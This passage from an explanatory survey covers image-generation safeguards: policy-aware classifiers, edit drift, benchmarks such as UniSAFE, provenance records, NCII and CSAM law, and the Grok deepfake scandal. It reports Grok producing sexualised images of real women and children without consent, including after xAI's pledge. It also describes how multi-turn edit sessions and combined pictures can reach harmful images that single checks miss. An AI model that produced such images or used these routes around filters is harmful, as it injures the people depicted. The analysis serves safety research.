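In another experiment, Piao and colleagues trained the general model on labelled examples under L1 alone. It then scored 100 on L1 and zero on the other four policies, because it had learned to call everything safe. Reinforcement learning on L1 avoided that collapse but raised the model's L1 score only from 47.5 to 50.

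### PolicyShiftGuard

The second study, *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), separates what a picture shows from whether a policy allows it. Three AI models recorded facts about each picture, such as whether it contained a weapon, a clear face or a medical setting, and the study used the majority answer. Fixed rules then turned those facts into verdicts. For example, one rule for social media blocks real graphic violence unless the picture is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport.

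Each test case gives the model a picture and seven policies, one for each category of risk, and the correct answer is to block the picture if any policy forbids it. The 2,000 cases use only 265 pictures, 262 of which should pass in some cases and be blocked in others. A model that relies on the picture alone must therefore get many cases wrong.

An F1 score can hide this failure. Half the cases should be blocked, so a program that blocked everything would get an F1 score of 67. Song and colleagues added the Policy Shift Score, which uses pairs of cases with the same picture and category but opposite correct answers. A pair counts only if the model gets both right, so a program that blocked everything would score zero.

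| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Policy Shift Score | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.6 | 20.6 | 4.8 | 0.27 s |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 10.5 | 3.30 s |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 53.4 | 51.0 | 4.0 | 0.15 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 | 5.96 s |
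| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0 | 90.1 | – | – |

SafeGuard-VL was built to adapt to new policies, but it almost never changed its answer correctly when the policy changed. The large commercial models did better, but still did far worse than people.

PolicyShiftGuard's advantage comes largely from training on matched pairs. Let s(block) be the score the model gives to the answer "unsafe" under a policy that forbids the picture, and s(pass) the score it gives to the same answer under a policy that permits it. The training penalty is

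L = max(0, m − [s(block) − s(pass)]).

The penalty is zero only when the first score exceeds the second by at least the margin m. If m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, the penalty is 0.8, even if "unsafe" was the right answer for the first policy. The model can reduce the penalty only by responding to the policy, because the picture is the same in both cases. Without this penalty, the average F1 score fell from 76.9 to 59.2.

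The averages in the table overstate PolicyShiftGuard's accuracy on new policies, because they combine 16 policies used in its training with 12 that were not. On the policies used in training, PolicyShiftGuard was 86.3 percent accurate and Gemini 70.1 percent. On the new ones, Gemini was more accurate, at 78.3 percent to PolicyShiftGuard's 69.9, although PolicyShiftGuard still had the higher Policy Shift Score. An operator who expects to write new rules often might be better off with a large general model, if the longer wait is acceptable.

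The study also gives mixed evidence for reasoning monitors. Written reasoning raised the Policy Shift Score of one general model, Qwen3.5-35B, from 18.6 to 29.8, but increased the time per picture from about a tenth of a second to 13 seconds. PolicyShiftGuard itself did worse when trained with written reasoning, with an average F1 score of 64.6 instead of 76.9. These are small models, and OpenAI's monitor may well behave differently.

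### The policy decides what a safeguard tracks

Song and colleagues' rules about faces show how much the judgment of an image depends on the text of the policy. The table shows the results of applying five of their policies separately to a selfie of an unknown woman and a portrait of a famous actor.

| Policy | What it blocks | Selfie | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | Identity documents, bank cards and contact details | Allowed | Allowed |
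| Street-view maps | Those items, clear faces and number plates | Blocked | Blocked |
| Stock photographs | Recognisable public figures, brands and copyrighted characters | Allowed | Blocked |
| Parody-friendly art tool | Counterfeit products | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bank identity check | Anything without an identity document or bank card | Blocked | Blocked |

The street-view policy only requires the safeguard to detect a face sharp enough to recognise, no matter whose it is. The stock-photograph policy requires it to recognise the actor as famous, either from its training or from a gallery of public figures. The face is irrelevant under the bank's policy, and the safeguard blocks both portraits because neither is an identity document.

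To catch the hijab edits, a monitor would have to determine whether two pictures show the same woman. None of these rules requires that comparison. Neither benchmark tests it, because each case contains a single picture.

### SafeEditor

A service can try to repair an unsafe picture instead of blocking it. SafeEditor, a model by Zhang and colleagues, takes a prompt and the picture an image generator made from it. It writes an assessment of the picture and, if it finds a problem, describes a small change and produces an edited version. It repeats this process on each edited version until it has no further changes to make.

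The researchers trained SafeEditor on 27,253 examples with up to four rounds of editing. GPT-4o wrote the assessments and the revised prompts, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 made the pictures. In one demonstration, SafeEditor turned a nude figure into a clothed portrait. In another, it removed only some of the holes in a disturbing face so that the picture kept some of its intended effect.

On two sets of harmful prompts, SafeEditor raised the share of safe pictures from 85.3 to 94.4 percent. The score for how well a picture matches its prompt fell from 33.6 to 32.6. PromptGuard made more of the pictures safe but lowered that score much more.

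SafeEditor also had a false alarm rate of only 0 to 0.35 percent on three sets of prompts, far below that of most filters in the comparison. But the researchers counted a false alarm only when SafeEditor still hadn't accepted a safe picture after three rounds. The test therefore recorded no error if SafeEditor altered a harmless picture once and then accepted the result, even though the user got something different from what they asked for.

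More rounds made the pictures safer, and their aesthetic scores also rose in the main results. In the appendix, however, Zhang and colleagues report some "over-caution" after several rounds, in which the emphasis on safety lowered the overall quality of the picture. They suggest that early rounds make the picture more attractive, which offsets a weaker match with the prompt, but that this advantage does not last.

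The tests started from text prompts, so they don't show what repair would do to an uploaded photograph of a real person. The similarity measures cover the whole picture and could miss a change to the person's face. Dressing a nude figure removes the sexual content, but if someone made the picture to humiliate a particular woman, the repaired version might still show her in a fake scene she never agreed to.

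### Monitors compared with matching

A monitor can judge a picture that nobody has reported. With a rule against sexual pictures of minors, it could have blocked the fake nudes in Almendralejo without identifying the girls. It can also consider context, allowing a historical photograph of a Nazi flag in a documentary but not on a recruitment poster.

A monitor has less evidence to work with when the harm depends on who is depicted. It may recognise a president, but it cannot recognise a private person without a reference to compare with the picture. A fake picture of an office worker drinking with friends looks like any other party photograph.

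A monitor's mistakes are also harder to predict. An engineer who knows how PDQ works can predict that it will always miss a picture turned by 15 degrees. A monitor's judgments can depend even on how the policy is arranged. When Song and colleagues shuffled the order and labels of the policies during the first stage of training, the larger model's average F1 score rose from 65.7 to 72.9, which suggests that the model trained without shuffling had relied partly on where a rule appeared in the text. An operator who rewrites one rule therefore has to test the others again.

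## Following a picture through a series of edits

A service can approve every step of an editing session and still end up with a picture it would have refused to make in a single step. To prevent this, a safeguard can compare each new picture with the previous one or with the original, or check the whole sequence against a policy, though each method misses different things.

### Three comparisons

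*EditAgent* (2026), a paper on an automated photo editor, includes a harmless example. The editor is told first to frost a window and then to add more daylight. It brightens the room by making the glass clear again.

Suppose a user asks for a clear window to be frosted and then for the room to be brighter, and the second edit makes the glass clear again. A comparison with the previous picture can miss the mistake, because clear glass does let in more light and the edit looks like a success. A comparison with the original misses it because that window was clear too, so the only difference is a brighter room. To catch the mistake, a check needs the whole sequence, which shows that the user asked for frosted glass and never withdrew the request. The same kind of mistake could compromise someone's privacy if one edit blurred a passer-by's face and a later request to sharpen the picture restored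 it.

Comparing each picture with the original works better when something changes a little at every step, but it also flags most of what the user asked for. By the third picture of the Freiburg session, nearly everything except the woman is different, so the check is useful only if it tests a particular property, such as her identity. The first picture is not always the right reference. If a user starts with an empty street and later adds a photograph of a friend, a check on the friend's face has to use that photograph.

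To check the whole sequence, the service must keep the earlier pictures and instructions. *EditAgent* runs this check after every edit from the second onward. An AI model receives the original, the current picture, the results of up to five earlier edits, and close-ups of the regions that small edits changed. It judges whether the current picture still satisfies each earlier request. If not, the model writes a repair instruction, such as frosting the glass again while keeping the room bright.

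Most commonly, the editing model itself does not use the session's history. *MTEdit* (2026), a dataset of editing sessions, calls this step-wise editing. It contrasts this with context-aware editing, in which the model also needs earlier pictures or instructions.

### UniSAFE: one target, four routes

Lee and colleagues tested whether a harmful picture is easier to obtain by some routes than by others. Their benchmark, UniSAFE, has 781 descriptions of unsafe target pictures in seven categories, including violence, hate and forged documents. For each target, the researchers prepared four kinds of request:

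- a text prompt alone
- a single edit of an existing picture
- an instruction to combine two pictures
- a four-turn session, in which the model makes a picture from text and then edits it three times.

The target stays the same, so differences between the four results come mainly from the route. Two experts reviewed each set of requests, with a third to break ties, and discarded any that could not plausibly lead to the target.

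The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful picture, for the two commercial systems and five of the open models.

| System | Text alone | Single edit | Two pictures combined | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 44.0 | 51.6 | 43.5 | 53.9 |
| BAGEL | 66.8 | 55.0 | – | 60.2 |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1 | 57.4 | – | 53.9 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 28.5 | 36.0 |
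| Nexus-GEN | 42.6 | 40.2 | 28.2 | 19.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8 | 44.9 | 26.1 | 17.4 |

Three AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, each classified pictures as harmful or not and rated their severity from 1 (no harm) to 3 (high risk), with 0 for a refusal. The researchers averaged the three models' assessments, then averaged the results so that every category counted equally, however many targets it had.

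To check the judges, three people rated a sample of the outputs on the same scale. Across 20 combinations of system and task, the correlation between the people's average ratings and the judges' was 0.962. The judges therefore rank systems and tasks much as people do, but averaging hides how often the two disagree about individual pictures.

The figures only partly support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that long sessions and combined pictures are especially risky for the commercial systems. For both GPT-5 and Gemini, all three judges found more violations in four-turn sessions than in requests made with text alone. But in both systems, the four-turn rate was only 2.3 points higher than the rate for a single edit, and one judge, GPT-5 Nano, found slightly fewer violations in the four-turn sessions than in the single edits. With 781 targets, some of a gap this small could be due to chance.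 Combining two pictures was the riskiest route for GPT-5 but not for Gemini, which produced harmful pictures about as often from text alone.

For these two systems, UniSAFE's evidence that a session is riskier than a text prompt is stronger than its evidence that four turns are riskier than one edit. Both systems were also much safer when they answered in text. GPT-5, for example, gave harmful answers to 6.2 percent of text-only requests.

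The open models produced harmful results less often than the commercial systems. On average, across the open models that support each task, 37.4 percent of four-turn sessions and 27.6 percent of combined pictures were harmful, compared with 42.6 and 39.2 percent for the commercial systems. Refusals don't explain the lower rates, because the open models never refused a request, and the researchers found no working safety filter in any of them.

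Lee and colleagues suspect that these models often misunderstand complex instructions and return something arbitrary, which is usually harmless. OmniGen2's results fit this explanation, since it produced a harmful picture from 55.8 percent of the text prompts but from only 17.4 percent of the four-turn sessions aimed at the same targets. BAGEL's four-turn rate, by contrast, was 60.2 percent. The violation rate does not distinguish failed edits from safe ones, so a low rate may rise once the model gets better at editing.

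All the UniSAFE targets are unsafe in themselves, so an accurate check of the finished picture could catch them without the session history. The history matters more when the last picture looks ordinary and the harm is in how it differs from an earlier one, as with the removed hijab.

### How small changes accumulate

Image editors usually learn from pairs of pictures, one before an edit and one after. From the second edit of a session onward, the "before" picture is the editor's own output, which may have slightly wrong colours or less texture than the training pictures. *ACEdit* (Dorfman, Goren and colleagues, 2026) attributes drift to this growing mismatch. An editor should preserve whatever the instruction does not mention, so it may preserve the flaws too, and each edit adds new ones.

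To measure drift, researchers built 252 chains of ten edits, each starting from a real photograph. Each edit changes something local, such as the colour of an object. The instructions in each chain never mention one or two chosen objects, so any change to those objects is unintended.

The table gives the results after ten edits. An AI judge rated consistency (how well the picture kept what it should have kept) and instruction following from 1 to 5. The middle column shows the embedding distance between the unmentioned objects and the original, so lower is better.

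| Editor | Consistency | Change in unmentioned objects | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 3.03 | 0.314 | 3.31 |
| The same, with ACEdit training | 3.85 | 0.203 | 3.38 |
| The same, but also given the original picture | 4.08 | 0.188 | 2.80 |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | 1.08 | 0.660 | 3.10 |
| The same, with MT-OPSD training | 1.29 | 0.505 | 3.16 |

The base version of FLUX.2-klein followed instructions nearly as well as the others but changed almost everything else in its pictures. Checking only whether each edit did what the user wanted would have revealed few problems. The two base-version editors ran at a lower resolution, which may explain part of the gap.

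MT-OPSD, the method from *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* that kept a chef recognisable over ten edits, improved consistency only from 1.08 to 1.29 in this test. A method that works well in one session may therefore not work well in others.

Giving the editor the original picture at every step reduced drift further, but it also undid earlier edits. In one session, a stool that the user had turned yellow at the third edit was blue again by the sixth. A safeguard that required pictures to stay close to the original would have a similar problem, since it would favour pictures that had lost the user's changes.

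Dorfman and colleagues found that models can maintain image quality over long sessions if each edit replaces the subject and the background, because the model then draws new content instead of copying old content. Drift is a problem for content that has to persist across edits, which for a safeguard that tracks a person is the face.

### Why the reference picture matters

Suppose a safeguard accepts two faces as the same person if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. Suppose also that every edit turns the embedding by 20 degrees. Each picture then has a similarity of 0.94 to the one before it and passes the check.

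If all the changes go in the same direction, the face after three edits is 60 degrees from the original, which is a similarity of 0.5, and it no longer matches. If each change is instead at right angles to the accumulated drift, the similarity to the original is 0.94 raised to the number of edits, and the match fails at the ninth edit. A check against the previous picture would pass in both cases.

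If each picture may differ from the previous one by at most ε, the picture after n edits may differ from the original by as much as nε. Applying the limit to the difference from the original instead keeps the total change within ε, however many edits are made.

In *ConserveEdit*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) call the first situation goalpost drift, because each altered picture becomes the new standard. Their software controls an image editor from outside. Before the first edit, it records what the instruction allows to change and what must stay, then measures every later candidate against that record, using ArcFace for faces. If a candidate fails, the software discards it and tries again.

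ConserveEdit also keeps its tests separate, so it rejects a candidate image if the face has changed too much, however good the rest is. A controller that adds everything into one score may accept a small change to a face because the requested object turned out so well.

In tests of this approach with the editor Qwen-Image-Edit, pasting only the edited region back into the original kept the rest of the picture identical. But when software chose the region and a face or piece of text lay next to it, this method still changed the face or text in 48 percent of edits. ConserveEdit reduced that to 2 percent, but it also caused many edits to fail, and only 53 percent succeeded while leaving the protected content intact. The test sessions were short, and the system protects whatever the first picture shows, even if that picture is harmful.

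### Drift in faces and retinas

Dorfman and colleagues did not score faces separately. The closest measurement for faces comes from Nair and colleagues, whose chains have only four edits. They report losses averaged over the four edits, so if the loss grows with each edit, the last picture has lost more than the average.

The similarity score can depend heavily on the kind of edit. In one of the two test sets, the score fell 19 percent when the editor Bagel-Edit changed the hair and 53 percent when it turned the head. A safeguard that compares faces with the original would therefore work much better in some sessions than in others of the same length.

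Nair and colleagues also counted about 25 unrequested changes for every 100 instructions, such as a new hair colour when the instruction concerned only the hairstyle. All the editors made more of these changes when editing older people and men, especially dark-skinned men. Loss of identity followed a different pattern, with Qwen-Edit tending to lose more of the likeness in women's faces and Flux-Dev in the faces of people with darker skin. A threshold that works for tracking one group through a session could therefore fail for another.

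Even ordinary edits can change a face considerably. *PRIVATEEDIT* (2026), a paper on editing portraits privately, measured an average similarity of 0.389 between faces before and after unmasked editing, compared with 0.766 for its masked method. It attributes the lower score to the model reshaping the face to suit the prompt, for instance by making it more symmetrical or "professional".

Medical imaging provides a more careful test of whether an edited picture still shows the same individual. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (*When the Edit Changes the Patient*, 2026) edited retinal scans to show how an eye disease might look at another stage. The edited scan should still show the same eye. They trained a network to tell whether two scans came from one eye, and set its threshold so that it accepted at most 0.1 percent of pairs from different eyes as matches.

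The network also makes mistakes on real scans. To avoid attributing those mistakes to the editor, the researchers counted an edited scan only if the network had matched two real scans of that eye. Four clinically trained readers also judged 240 pairs each, without knowing which method had produced the edits.

All three editing methods produced realistic scans and made the intended changes about equally well. But when the researchers tuned one method, SDEdit, only for realism and editing success, readers judged the edited scan to show a different eye more often than the same eye. With the other two methods, readers recognized the eye about as well as they did in real pairs. With all three, stronger edits preserved less of the patient's identity.

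These were single edits of increasing strength rather than chains of edits, and the results may not carry over to faces. They do show that an edited picture can look real and follow the instruction but no longer depict the same patient, which tests of realism and instruction following would miss.

### Which systems examine the whole chain

*EditAgent* checks the current picture against every earlier request, and ConserveEdit checks it against the original. Both checks are meant to improve the edits, and neither applies a safety policy. *AnchorEdit* scores the picture against the first and previous ones, also to measure editing quality.

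OpenAI's account of ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes checks on a single request. If the image tool receives earlier pictures from the conversation, the reasoning monitor examines them too. But OpenAI does not say whether the monitor compares the result with the first upload or applies any rule to the whole session.

The UniSAFE results also do not reveal what Google's and OpenAI's filters do. Lee and colleagues suggest that comparing the four-turn results with the others could help show whether a filter considers the conversation or judges each turn alone. But in their formula for the task, the model receives only the previous picture and the new instruction for each edit, so a filter tested this way would have no history to examine unless the service linked the requests itself. The violation rates therefore cannot show how well a check of the full session would work.

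### Signed histories, watermarks and stored fingerprints

A service can compare a picture only with earlier pictures it has. If someone made the first two edits elsewhere, the service making the third edit receives what looks like an original.

One response is to work out the edit history from the picture itself. *SEED* tests this with its 91,526 edited faces. Given only the final picture, software has to list which features changed, such as the lips, the eyes or a hat, and in what order. This gets harder with more edits, because later ones can overwrite the traces of earlier ones. Fine detail in the picture helps, even when the image quality is poor. But even a correct list would not recover the original face.

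The alternative is to record a picture's history as it happens. Young and colleagues compare three kinds of provenance record, each of which can link an edited picture to an earlier one.

| Record | Where the link is | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed history (C2PA) | In the file, which names the parent picture and lists the edits | Software that removes the information, or changes the picture without signing a new record |
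| Watermark | In the pixels, usually as a number that points to a stored record | Edits or attacks that erase the mark, or a service that cannot read it |
| Stored fingerprint | In a database that pairs a perceptual hash of the picture with its record | Edits that change the hash too much, false matches, or no access to the database |

The signed history is the most exact of the three. The signer includes a cryptographic hash of the picture, so anyone who checks the file can tell whether the picture has changed since it was signed. But the record is only attached to the picture, and a platform can remove it without changing the picture itself.

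A watermark stays in the picture when the attached record is lost. If the watermark contains an identification number, a service can use it to look up the record. But AI editing can erase watermarks, even some that withstand conventional distortions.

A fingerprint adds nothing to the picture, so nobody can remove it. But it has the weaknesses of any perceptual hash. Young and colleagues consider it useful for investigators but too unreliable for high-confidence results.

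Researchers considered a picture that a company creates and signs on its own secure servers. They found 60 possible combinations of results, depending on which of the three records survive and whether those records agree. Only 20 give high confidence. In these, either the signed record is attached and matches the picture, or a watermark leads to a stored record that matches it.

In both situations, the picture must be identical to the one the company signed. After any further edit, the watermark may still lead to the old record, but the hash no longer matches. This suggests a connection between the two pictures without proving what happened in between. To keep a chain at high confidence, every editor has to sign a new record that names the previous picture as the new one's parent.

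### When a picture moves to another service

Suppose the woman in the Freiburg session downloads her selfie after the second edit and adds the snow with another company's software. If the file still has its signed history and the second company supports the standard, the new record can list the selfie as the parent, which preserves the link to the first photograph.

If she instead posts the selfie on a social network that removes the attached information, and later uploads a copy from there, the second company has to rely on a watermark or a fingerprint. It may not be able to read the first company's watermark, because companies often restrict access to their detectors, partly to keep attackers from using them to learn how to defeat the mark. Even if the second company has the identification number, it needs access to the store that holds the record. Young and colleagues say that the industry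 still has to work out how to run such stores, including whether to have a central collection.

California's AI Transparency Act may reduce how often pictures lose their provenance records. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, while amendments were still in progress, that the law will require large online platforms to retain standard provenance data from January 2027, where technically feasible. This would help with pictures that arrive with a record, but openly available image models can produce pictures that never had one.

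A surviving record may also be misleading. The owner of a personal computer usually controls its software and can make it sign false statements. Even a truthful record can give the wrong impression. If someone uses AI to make a trivial change to a genuine news photograph, a simple label may show only that the picture is AI-modified. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edit took place and, where possible, including a small copy of the picture before the edit.

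That small copy would also help someone follow a person through the chain, because it shows what the face looked like before the edit, which the list of edits alone does not. A complete signed history of the Freiburg session could show that the snowy selfie came from a photograph of a woman with a partly covered face, and which tools made each change, but it would not show whether the face the model invented under the covering was hers.

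## Deciding whether a depicted person is real, identifiable and consenting

In the Freiburg session, the editor had to generate part of the woman's face. If it did so inaccurately and made her look more like her sister in the snowy selfie, a face matcher might match the selfie to the sister. The selfie would still be a picture of the woman, because the user made it from her photograph.

A similarity score measures how alike two faces look, but rules about using someone's likeness usually depend on other facts, such as whether the picture shows a real person, whether anyone could recognize them, and whether they agreed.

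### Resemblance, depiction, identifiability and consent

Whether a picture depicts a particular person depends on how it was made, for example which photograph the user uploaded or whom the prompt named. A picture can look like someone without depicting them. Someone is identifiable if other people can work out who they are, which depends on what those people know. A colleague might recognise a woman from her coat and desk when a stranger with an excellent face matcher could not. Consent depends on what the person agreed to, which the picture does not show.

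In an ordinary holiday photograph, the first three go together. They come apart in harder cases:

| Picture | Whom does it resemble? | Whom does it depict? | Whom could others identify? | Whose consent matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a singer's lookalike | Both women | The lookalike | Either, depending on the viewer | The lookalike's, and arguably the singer's if someone uses her name |
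| A generated face close to one in the training data | The person in the training data | Unclear | Perhaps that person | Unclear |
| An intimate picture made from a woman's photograph, showing her tattoo but not her face | Nobody, as far as a face matcher can tell | The woman | The woman, if the viewer knows the tattoo | The woman's |
| A generated picture of a fictional person | Probably somebody | Nobody real | Nobody, unless the resemblance is close | Nobody's |

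If someone posts a sexual picture of a singer's lookalike under the singer's name, it can humiliate the singer even though nobody used a picture of her. A safeguard that compares faces might block the picture, but it might also stop the lookalike from editing her own holiday photographs. A more accurate face matcher would help only a little, because the two women look alike.

### How similar is similar enough

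*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and MIT, describes a case that police could face, in which someone has an AI-generated intimate picture of an adult in a place where possessing NCII is illegal. The picture is NCII if the person depicted is real, but not if she is fictional.

The paper finds that existing guidance does not specify how closely a picture must resemble a real person, which features count, or whether an automated tool must reach the same decision as a human investigator.

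How hard it is to tell whether a depicted person is real depends on how someone made the picture. A face swap starts with a real person's face, and so may an edit that redraws only part of a photograph, so the result can contain a real person's likeness. A picture generated entirely from text may reproduce a face from the training data fully, partly, or not at all.

The matches between synthetic and real faces mentioned earlier come from a study of six face recognition systems trained on generated faces. The researchers could link generated faces to real ones in the training data in every dataset they examined, but they argued that passing a similarity threshold does not prove that a real face leaked into the generated pictures. Their human reviewers found false positives, including matches with no visible face. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, which is harder to deal with because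 it leaves no agreed answer to use when setting the threshold.

Near-exact copying of whole training pictures seems rare. Another study in the paper's review found 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most often repeated training pictures, or about 0.03 percent. But a generated face can closely resemble a real one even when the rest of the picture is new, so this figure does not measure how often real faces reappear.

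Human judgements of identity also differ from computed similarity. This finding comes from a study of pictures made without deep learning, so the difference could be larger or smaller for current image models. Which measure matters more depends on the harm. Human judgement matters more if a woman fears that her colleagues will recognise her in a fake picture, while computed similarity matters more if she fears that a stranger will trace her with a face search engine.

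A face matcher has nothing to compare in the picture with the tattoo. Forensic researchers have identified people by tattoos, skin marks, and knuckle and vein patterns, but it is unclear whether anyone has tested these methods on synthetic images. An image model might copy a tattoo accurately, distort it or add one that the person does not have. A service that had the original upload would have better evidence, because it could check whether the body came from a photograph of a real woman.

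Establishing that someone is fictional is even harder. A match can be evidence that a person is real, but a failed search means only that the software did not find them in that gallery. Most people are not in any gallery that an image service could search.

### How laws word the test

How much identifiability matters legally depends on the country, the kind of picture and what the accused did with it. The table follows the paper's account of the law.

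| Law | What it prohibits | Must the person be real and identifiable? | Does consent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, intimate images of adults | Creating them, sharing them or threatening to share them | Yes | Yes |
| England and Wales, CSAM | Creating, possessing or distributing it | No | No |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Distributing intimate images | Yes, including when the person is a child | Yes, for adults |
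| US federal law on synthetic CSAM | Creating or distributing it | Not if the picture is obscene | No |
| Minnesota's HF 1606 | Letting users nudify a picture, doing it for them or advertising the service | Yes | The paper lists no exception for consent |

In England and Wales, whether a photorealistic picture is CSAM does not depend on any of the four judgements. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which include realistic AI-generated pictures, and a 2009 law covers cartoons and other unrealistic images. A safeguard applying these laws has to assess the person's apparent age and what the picture shows, but not whether the child exists.

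US federal law differs because the Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) that the Constitution protects purely synthetic imagery unless it is obscene or depicts an actual, identifiable child. Obscenity depends partly on community standards and on whether the work has serious artistic or other value, which software cannot easily measure. The outcome of a US case can therefore depend on whether the image shows an identifiable child, even when the outcome of the same case in England would not.

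The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to distribute non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but not to create or possess it. Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it private has not committed the federal offence, although some states ban creating such pictures. In England and Wales, creating the picture is a crime.

Laws against the tools differ in whether a tool's intended purpose matters. In England and Wales, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 bans programs made with the intention of producing NCII or CSAM. Texas law also depends on the developer's intent, and Tennessee's depends on what the designer built the tool to do. Minnesota's HF 1606 applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service that lets users nudify a picture of an identifiable person, whatever the service's intended purpose. It exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic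 skill from the user.

A general-purpose image editor could break Minnesota's law more easily than it could break a law based on intent. To comply, it would need to decide whether a person is identifiable before each edit that undresses them. Almost any real person in a clear photograph is identifiable to someone, so the simplest policy would be to refuse to undress any realistic-looking person, though this would also block some edits of fictional adults.

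Testing a tool can create illegal pictures. Researchers asked 155 face-swap services to put faces into nude images, and 70 percent did. The same problem arises when a woman suspects that someone has trained a model to make intimate pictures of her. Generating pictures to compare with her photograph would create new intimate pictures of her.

The EU has banned nudification tools since 2 December 2026. European regulators had already begun to apply data protection law to nudification. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, from May 2026, describes their argument that making sexualised pictures of identifiable people may be unlawful processing of personal and biometric data. Italy's regulator said deepfakes need both an ordinary legal basis for using the data and one of the special conditions for sensitive data. On this argument, a company could break the law by processing the photograph,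 even if nobody published the result.

### What xAI's pledge required

Elon Musk announced on 24 December 2025 that users of his social network X could edit pictures there with Grok, his company xAI's chatbot. Harrison Dupré notes in *Is Grok Still Being Used to Create Nonconsensual Sexual Images* that users could alter a picture without the permission or knowledge of the person who had posted it.

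Within days, users were asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. That figure is based on separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

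The group's own estimate was about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It examined a random sample of 20,000 out of roughly 4.6 million Grok images and scaled up the results, so the estimate for children is based on about 100 images. The totals count images by what they show, so they do not establish how many of the people were real or had consented. But many of the requests were to alter photographs of real people, often strangers to the user.

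On 14 January 2026, X's safety team announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The restriction applied to all users, including paying subscribers, according to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). X also said it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing, but only where such pictures are illegal.

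The pledge's sentence about editing could mean either photographs in which someone already wears a bikini or edits that put someone in one. The second reading fits the complaints that prompted the pledge, and *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) describes the pledge that way. Under that reading, a safeguard has to examine the finished picture or predict from the instruction what it will show.

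The pledge required X to make only one of the four judgements, whether the picture depicts a real person. X also had to judge whether the clothing was revealing, but that is a question about the picture's content. It did not have to work out who the person was, whether anyone else could identify her or whether she had consented. Under a strict version of the rule, X would refuse a woman trying out a bikini on her own photograph, just as it would refuse a stranger making the same edit.

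This makes the pledge easier to keep than a rule that depends on consent. When a user uploads a photograph, the service can assume that any realistic-looking person in it is real. It will then wrongly refuse some edits of AI-generated people, but that is much less harmful than undressing a real person.

The assumption works less well for pictures generated from text, because Grok was supposed to allow some nudity. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) quotes a post Musk wrote on the day of the pledge, which said Grok should allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)" for users who had enabled adult content. A picture of an actress named in the prompt depicts a real person. The model could also produce a face close to a real one when the prompt names nobody, and there is no agreed threshold for how close it must be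 to count as a real person's.

### What reporters found after the pledge

The pledge about editing covered Grok's account on X. The Grok app and website were still producing realistic nude images of real people the next day, according to reports by Wired, Bellingcat and The Verge that Harrison Dupré lists. Users could therefore get different results for the same photograph depending on where they made the request.

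Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok after X announced the restrictions. *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Grok sometimes made sexualised pictures of people even when the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent. The reporters had stated the lack of consent, which a picture cannot show. A safeguard that refused all sexualised edits of real people would not have needed the warning.

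The restrictions had some effect. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualized images in the same large numbers.

A Wired investigation in June found sexualised AI-generated pictures of prominent women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the pictures at the links Wired found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* that users could still make such pictures. Pictures that are still online are weaker evidence against xAI's pledge than newly generated ones, because they may be older than the safeguard.

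The difficulty of identifying people is a weak excuse for these findings, because famous women are the easiest people to include in a reference gallery and many viewers can recognise them without one.

### The lawsuits and the company's position

In July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, alleging that he had used Grok to make CSAM and non-consensual sexual pictures. In its complaint, xAI called Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (Novak 2026, *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*). xAI also said in a court filing that it had helped get at least 244 users arrested over CSAM.

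Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, on 23 November over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Stanciuc (2026), in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*, calls these the first lawsuits by US states over the issue. The Attorney General of Virginia's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* alleges that Grok could turn a single photograph of a person into a realistic nude or sexual picture without their knowledge.

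Both cases rely on consumer protection law. The states allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. A court could therefore decide much of either case by comparing what the companies told the public with how Grok behaved, without settling how closely a picture must resemble someone.

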